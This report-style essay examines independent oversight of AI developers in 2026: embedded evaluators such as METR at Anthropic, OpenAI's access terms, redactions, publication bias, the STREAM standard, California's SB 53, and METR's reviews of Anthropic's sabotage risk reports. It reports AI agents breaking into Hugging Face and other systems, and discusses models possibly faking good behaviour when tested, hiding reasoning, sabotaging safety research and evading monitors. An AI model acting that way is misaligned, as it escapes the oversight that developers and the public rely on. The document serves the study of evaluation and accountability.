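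The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee's faulty memory could otherwise be published as a fact about the company. But it causes problems in combination with the other terms, which let OpenAI pick the employees Apollo can interview and withhold records for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo could then hear about a problem and have no independent way to confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn what it was.

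OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. But someone still has to decide whether an objection is really about confidentiality, and people at OpenAI may sincerely believe that it is even when it is not. A rule that named the protected categories in advance, as Anthropic's does, would leave less room for motivated reasoning.

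### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff helps an evaluator only if the staff are willing to talk. Before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

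The three researchers have since criticised the agreements as a retreat from Altman's public promise to give evaluators access like an employee's, and they think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

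OpenAI responds that it drew up the procedures with advice from the assessors, and that the procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also presents the agreements as a first phase. People who have just lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly, while an employer has an interest in saying that it dismissed them for breaking rules. An outsider cannot say who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared.

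Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who know of a problem now have reason to wonder what kinds of help to an evaluator would count as misconduct. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would the private interviews that METR has asked developers to allow. The signatories of the open letter also asked for protection from retaliation.

### Tests by a competitor

A rival company has no wish to make the product it tests look good. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other, and both published their results that August. OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included how often the models made up facts and how well they resisted attempts to get around their safety training. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models for flattery of users,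 willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the results were less partisan than one might expect. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most of the measures Anthropic used. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. Its own reasoning models refused less often but got more answers wrong, and a company could describe either pattern as the safer one.

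A rival also has mixed incentives. Each company knew the other was about to publish results about its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Both also benefit if the public thinks AI companies can check one another without a regulator. The tests covered models that anyone could already use, and neither company could inspect the other's training or internal incidents. Neither company seems likely to give a competitor the access that METR now has at Anthropic.

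### Why developers want limits

Developers have real secrets to protect, and some would be dangerous if the wrong people learned them. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it will consider sharing details when an assessment requires them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to a METR report on the pace of the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up the work would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

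That argument is plausible, but it is also very convenient for a company with competitors. An evaluator often needs the information a developer regards as its most valuable secret to judge the risk. For example, the method that made a model's training faster may determine how soon a more dangerous model will arrive.

Evaluators can leak information by accident as well as on purpose. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the secrets it handles. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR's team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they obtained nothing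 sensitive, but the incidents show why a developer might worry about what it shares with an evaluator.

Some of the proposed precautions would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having the developer's staff observe embedded teams, and banning evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. An observer could stop someone from copying a file, but an employee is unlikely to speak frankly about a manager's decision while a colleague listens. The ban would prevent evaluators from comparing developers and make them more dependent on the one where they were working. Applying it to individuals instead of whole organisations would reduce that problem, and METR already does this in part by separating its teams.

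### Objections to embedded evaluators

#### Too few people

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that METR's six-person team can audit a leading AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He has seen auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they reached but leave the rest unexamined.

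Small teams can do useful work on a narrow question. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But it is harder for small teams to show that problems are absent. For example, a six-person team might be able to read a random tenth of a company's records. If 20 records each reveal a different serious incident, the team has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If only one record does, the team has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The odds are worse if the company chooses which records to show.

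Evaluators can use AI to get through more material, but the analysis may be less reliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Using the developer's own model adds another risk, because a model that hides misbehaviour might also leave it out of a summary.

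#### Shared circles

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR bans gifts from AI companies' employees, which addresses the most obvious version of this concern but not the influence of friendships, former colleagues or the hope of a future job.

Some overlap is hard to avoid because Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise when a test is failing, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims, and few people outside this small field have the experience. The bias could also work against the company. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it warns that people could lose control of advanced systems. A donor who shares that fear might welcome an alarming report. The more serious danger may be that evaluators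 and developers overlook the same things because they learned the field together. Evaluators from other backgrounds, such as the biologists at SecureBio or aviation accident investigators, could help.

#### Dependence on being invited back

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The Hugging Face investigation offers some direct evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data.

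METR and its partner Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

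To its credit, METR was open about a pressure that no publication clause removes. It had no payment at stake, but it worried about losing future access, for itself and for others, and it could see softer wording as in the public interest. Because that is a good reason to soften a report, it is harder to resist than a bribe. A multi-year agreement that the developer could not end because of a finding would reduce the pressure.

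### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to spot dangerous risks before they harm the public, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because a large bank gets teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

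Bank examiners in the United States differ from METR more in their independence and authority than in size. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. National banks pay for their own supervision, but the regulator sets the fees, so an individual examiner loses nothing by delivering bad news. The regulator can also order a bank to change its practices. METR is working inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can't order Anthropic to change anything.

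METR can publish what it finds, whereas US law keeps most of what bank examiners find in a particular bank confidential. METR has to rely on publicity because it has no legal power, so disputes over redaction matter more for AI evaluators than for bank examiners.

Developers could adopt parts of the Gujarat scheme without waiting for a regulator. Several could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, which would fit Anthropic's stated preference for pooled money. Random assignment would be harder to arrange, because few organisations can do the work and a developer would have to trust whichever one was chosen. Back-checks look easier. A second evaluator would rerun a random sample of the first one's tests and read a sample of the same records, and the first would know in advance that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues never tried back-checks without random assignment and central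 payment, so nobody knows how well they would work alone.

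## Disclosing results that count against the conclusion

A second evaluator can repeat a measurement only if they know that somebody took it, so they cannot check results that a developer never mentions. Many of these unmentioned results are disconfirming, meaning they count against the conclusion the developer is defending.

### How sound studies add up to a false picture

Suppose a drug improves patients' scores on a depression scale by 2 points more than a placebo does. Many teams test it competently, and chance scatters their estimates around the true figure with a standard deviation of 2 points. If journals publish only the half of the trials with the larger estimates, the average published benefit will be about 3.6 points, an overestimate caused by publication bias. A reader who checked every published trial would find no mistakes. Pooling the trials would make things worse by narrowing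 the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Selective publication is hard to measure because unpublished trials are hard to find. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), knew that the agency's files contained them. A company seeking approval for a drug has to give the agency its trial results, good and bad, along with the plans it wrote before the trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared those files with what journals had published on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

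The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared as negative. As a result, 94 per cent of the 51 published trials appeared positive. The drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

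Each drug still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or editors had rejected them, but the effect on readers is the same either way.

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately and two as positive, and six were unpublished. A reader of the journals would see a success rate of 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by the FDA's judgment. Reporting was clearly better than for the older drugs, but this comparison rests on few trials, and 40 per cent of the unfavourable ones were still missing.

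### Laws that require results

The rules changed between the two groups of trials. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law then required the sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors must do this whether or not a journal publishes the trial, and fines can exceed $10,000 a day.

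Many sponsors fail to report clinical trial results when the law requires it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41 per cent on time and 64 per cent in total. The regulator had not yet fined anyone. Drug companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, even though they had more money at stake in the results. They probably have staff whose job is to file the paperwork, which suggests that many results go missing through neglect rather than a wish to hide them.

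The register is useful even when sponsors don't report results as required. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because each trial had an entry, whereas Turner had needed a regulator's files to learn that some trials existed.

### What a reader needs in order to know what is missing

AI developers have no such register. A reader of a safety case sees the evaluations that the developer chose to include and cannot tell whether they are five out of five or five out of 20, which matters a great deal when a team can pick one clean result from several. To judge what is missing, the reader needs at least:

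- a list of every evaluation the developer started, including any it abandoned or replaced, with the reason;
- the elicitation attempts that failed, as well as the one that produced the reported score;
- incidents and near misses, and any period when monitoring was not working;
- a statement of what the developer removed before publication, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

Without a report of failed elicitation attempts, which may seem too dull to include, a reader can't tell whether the score was still rising when the team stopped.

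A complete list of evaluations could be very long, since a developer may run the same test on hundreds of training snapshots. The developer could group routine runs by type and give a count, and individually list any evaluation whose result could have gone into the safety case. It could also mark the evidence that matters most, so that readers know where an omission could do the most damage. METR recommended this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), asking Anthropic to spell out which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

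### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to standardise such reporting. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 items, grouped under six headings, apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

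| Heading | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability the test measures and the threat it relates to; which results would show that the model has or lacks that ability; a sample question and answer. |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders. |
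| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and how testers adapted to them; the techniques used to bring out the model's ability. |
| Performance | Typical and best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions. |
| Baseline | With a human comparison: who took part and how the developer recruited them; their scores, and how their test differed from the model's; what the developer did to get their best work. Without one: why not, and what it compared the model with instead. |
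| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what result would have refuted it, and whether the developer preregistered this; predictions for the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements about them. |

A report earns one point for each item it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. One item, for example, covers which results would show that the model has or lacks an ability. A developer gets half a point for stating whether the score could be strong evidence either way. To get the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test.

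Several items make disconfirming evidence harder to leave out. Some developers have published scores only for models with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. The item on disagreements is unusual and valuable because readers rarely learn when some of a company's own experts objected to its interpretation. The item on time matters because a team with two days to interpret a worrying score has little chance to act on it.

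STREAM has a large gap, however, because it grades only the evaluations that appear in a report. None of its 28 items requires a list of the others, so a developer could run five evaluations, report only the three reassuring ones and still get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues are clear that the standard measures reporting and not safety, so a report on badly flawed tests can also comply. Another item, requiring developers to state how many evaluations they started but did not report, would close much of the gap with little extra work.

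### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

Reporting rules depend on developers knowing what they have to report. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents.

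Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had relied on an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records to share with METR, so preparing files for an outsider was enough to uncover the incident without METR having to find it.

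Readers could not tell how many relevant runs the first search had left out, although the figure of 141,000 made it sound exhaustive. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

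Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but there were only four. A search that misses three in ten incidents of this kind would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be easier to miss.

Anthropic says the first search was limited by the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. Publishing early was reasonable, since waiting for a complete search would have kept the public and other developers uninformed for longer. A developer can publish early if it describes how it searched and what it left out, and corrects the account later, as Anthropic did.

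### Contractor traffic without safeguards

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a much longer gap. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases not very thoroughly.

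A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Because nothing was being logged, Anthropic could have truthfully said that its monitors had recorded no misuse on these platforms. A safety case that cites an absence of detected misuse needs to state which traffic the monitors covered.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

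The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this review. Anthropic conceded that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would look like everyone else's in that group. Finding no problem in thirty transcripts doesn't rule out that about one in ten of the group is concerning. Staff could have read the remaining 348 in a few days.

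The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, which rated the risk from its models as very low. That report did not consider the feedback platforms. In August the company raised the rating to low and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. That was the right inference, because a failure that goes unnoticed for 11 months is evidence that the company may miss others, and fixing the setting does not remove that doubt. Some of the medical journals that Goldacre and colleagues wrote to were less willing to correct the record.

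### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic did not know about the missing facts in these two cases, but a developer that redacts a report, removing passages before publication, knows what it is leaving out. When Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in its 2025 pilot report, METR judged them in four ways.

*Scope* is what kind of material the developer removed and how much. *Justification* is whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gives in public. *Balance* is whether the developer, in making the redactions, reasonably weighed its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. *Materiality* is whether the removed passages affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

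A redaction can remove important evidence and still be justified. Anthropic redacted its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, including an estimate of the increase in effective compute used for training. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. METR relied on the estimate but agreed that publishing it could help competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that the estimate existed and that METR had seen it.

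METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same tests in March 2026 to five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also found that the public safety label should have mentioned operational security as well. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the five redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

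These tests apply only to text that somebody wrote and then removed. While reviewing the same report, METR learned privately of methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments, which measured how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This slightly reassured METR about that ability but made it a little more suspicious of the report's other experiments. METR also learned that an automated scan of training environments had failed for 4 per cent of them, though staff had done a basic check of those. Neither fact was in the report, so neither counted as a redaction, and METR did not review whether leaving such things out was appropriate.

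A report with no redactions can still be mostly uncheckable. This was roughly true of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered by METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. There were no redactions for METR to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. A reviewer should therefore also ask what the developer showed them that the report leaves out.

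### The evidence that only METR could read

In November 2026, redactions limited what the public could learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they contained.

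This case is much harder than the one in March by METR's own criteria, because the scope was wide and the redacted material was central to the conclusions. Even if the justification is sound, the balance still has to be judged. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers of METR's assessment have only one team's conclusions and cannot find out whether another team would have disagreed, as Silberzahn and colleagues' analysts did over the football data.

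*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, describes a smaller omission. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR used one of the private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. If Brinsa's account is right, the public sentence was accurate but left out an important doubt, because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a doubling of progress. The missing words would probably not have helped a competitor.

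### Secrecy and ways to live with it

Some information is worth keeping secret. A full record of attempts to get a model to help with a pathogen would show an attacker which prompts failed and which one worked. Details of a monitoring system could help people evade it, and future models might learn those details from their training data. Keeping trade secrets can also matter for safety, if McCandlish is right that rivals could use them to develop AI faster.

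Secrecy can also make developers more willing to look for problems. Anthropic was candid about its contractors and got an embarrassing headline, while no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If only the developers that search thoroughly have bad news to report, the public may conclude that they are the careless ones. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to disclose what it finds, rather than leaving disclosure voluntary.

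Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it shows this information to trusted evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this can work yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies do not make standard claims about this risk and nobody has a settled method for measuring it, so an evaluator can offer only a judgement. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements.

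Her objection is strongest for ambiguous evidence and much weaker for simple facts. A trusted reader can reliably confirm that a test had 200 questions, or that a developer ran 12 evaluations and reported all 12. STREAM uses trusted readers in this way when it lets a developer leave a hazardous detail out of its report, provided the developer gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement about it. For ambiguous evidence, it would help if two or more readers worked separately and each published a conclusion.

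Escrow suits evidence that outsiders cannot see yet. The developer deposits the complete record with a third party, which releases it on a set date or after a serious accident. Readers learn nothing from the record until then, but the author knows that somebody may eventually compare the public version with the full one. A set date works well for trade secrets, which lose value as competitors catch up, but badly for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, which may be as dangerous in ten years as they are now.

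A developer can sometimes paraphrase an incident instead of redacting it in full. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it whether the August report omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model replied that one fully redacted incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and that the company could have published it in abstracted form. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

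### California's disclosure law and whistleblowers

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosure. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, these larger developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They do not have to list every evaluation, so the law does not solve the problem that Turner found.

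The law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements resemble METR's tests of scope and justification. But the law does not require a developer to reveal whether its conclusion depends on the redacted text, or to show that text to anyone independent before publication.

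Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The narrow definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's contractor gap would probably not qualify, and its models' break-ins might not either. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

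False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. People who reason towards the answer they want are sincere, so they easily meet the good-faith requirement. A court would have to decide whether the statements were also reasonable, and it would need the undisclosed evidence to do so.

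Often only an employee knows that evidence against the conclusion exists. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox's report. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the company's risk report or the documents behind it. Any reviewer can ask the same question.

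Senate Bill 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents from retaliation when they report a reasonable belief that their company is creating a serious catastrophic danger or breaking the bill's rules. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

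That list of recipients does not include outside evaluators. An engineer who tells METR about an unreported test result would need the developer's permission or the protection of some other law. Without either, the engineer risks dismissal, and OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over information they shared with outsiders. The protection also covers only employees, so it would not have helped most of the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms. In April 2026, only a tip from outside the company revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including one of Anthropic's most capable.

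## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the dangers of its own models in five rounds. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but disputed part of the reasoning. The value of these endorsements depends on why METR kept accepting the conclusion despite these objections.

### The pilot report of October 2025

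Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for an argument that Anthropic's policy at the time would require once its models became capable enough. The company would have to argue that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. The pilot report made such an argument about Claude Opus 4, which customers were already using. It concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had met a risk threshold set in advance. Reviewers therefore had no fixed threshold to judge the report against.

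The argument combined three general claims about the model with an examination of nine routes to catastrophe. METR gave a verdict on each.

| Step in the argument | METR's verdict | A doubt METR raised |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of work on its own. | Agreed | Anthropic cited how easily users could trick the model, which says little about how well it handles complex work. |
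| On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. | Mostly agreed | The claim did not say how complex a task had to be. |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next. | Mostly agreed | Auditors had found planted faults in test models, but those faults were broad and easy to trigger. |
| None of the nine routes, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models, adds much risk. | Agreed on all nine | For those two routes in particular, Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the sabotage. |

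The third claim partly depended on the second. Anthropic relied on tests in which Opus 4 behaved well, and argued that a model behaving well only because it recognised the tests would have revealed this in its written reasoning. METR replied that recognising a test might be too simple to require written reasoning, so a claim about complex tasks might not cover it. This flaw only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

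METR saw much more than the public did, including the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's behavioural tests and some internal evidence about the model's abilities. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which the report's argument seemed to depend. One was that training had put no pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Such pressure would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues add that working with the reviewers led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly to make their reasoning more faithful.

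This correction is probably the best evidence in the series that a reviewer's questions can improve a safety argument. The first answer erred in Anthropic's favor, though a single error does not prove bias. METR was less able to check the other answers. It planned private interviews with employees who had not seen those answers, but had completed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify the estimates of computing power it used to judge how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond earlier models.

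An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published review. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues, although a few in the published review were new. The published review covers only the final version of Anthropic's report, so readers can't tell from it how weak the original argument was.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the pilot for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Like METR, they endorsed the rating but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. According to Anthropic (2025), the team could read every redacted passage, as could technical employees in general. Insiders know where to look, but they work for the company that wrote the report. METR also received a draft of the internal review soon after it began work, so the two endorsements aren't fully independent. By contrast, the reviewers of DeepMind's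 safety case first read it separately to avoid influencing one another.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time might have settled some disagreements but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a full sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 because it did not want its compliance to rest on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had passed a capability threshold. Anthropic published the report shortly after the model's launch and again rated the risk very low but not negligible.

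METR agreed in March, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. This time it published separate reviews of the report it first received and of a revised version dated 3 March, and recommended the first review to readers. METR (2026) lists the differences between the two reviews in an appendix, so readers can now see the original argument despite the revision.

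METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. That is reasonable evidence against frequent or conspicuous failures, but much weaker evidence about rare sabotage or about what the model might do inside Anthropic, where several of the routes to catastrophe begin. A clean record also depends on somebody noticing the incidents. Staff found the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement was accurate, because the model was not in public use at the time of the break-in, but in March neither METR nor Anthropic knew the model's full record. In the pilot review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because a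 claim to have found none would otherwise be unconvincing.

METR's review in May was harsher. It covered a section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

A survey of how staff used the model was an important part of the evidence. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that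 AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it by itself, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR wrote that with only the original report as evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

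### The August report

Anthropic raised its risk rating gradually. In the spring it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said it would need to work faster on reducing risks to keep them low. On 14 August it published a 186-page report on its models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic now rated the risk from misalignment as low instead of very low, though it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. METR had endorsed the old rating for weaker models, so the new one doesn't mean that METR was wrong.

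Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rebuilt the argument around eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts.
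6. They are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The pilot's first claim, that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, is not among the eight. It was the only one of the three general claims that METR had accepted without significant reservations. METR had also given the model's limited abilities as one reason for tolerating flaws in the other two claims, so the same flaws matter more without the first.

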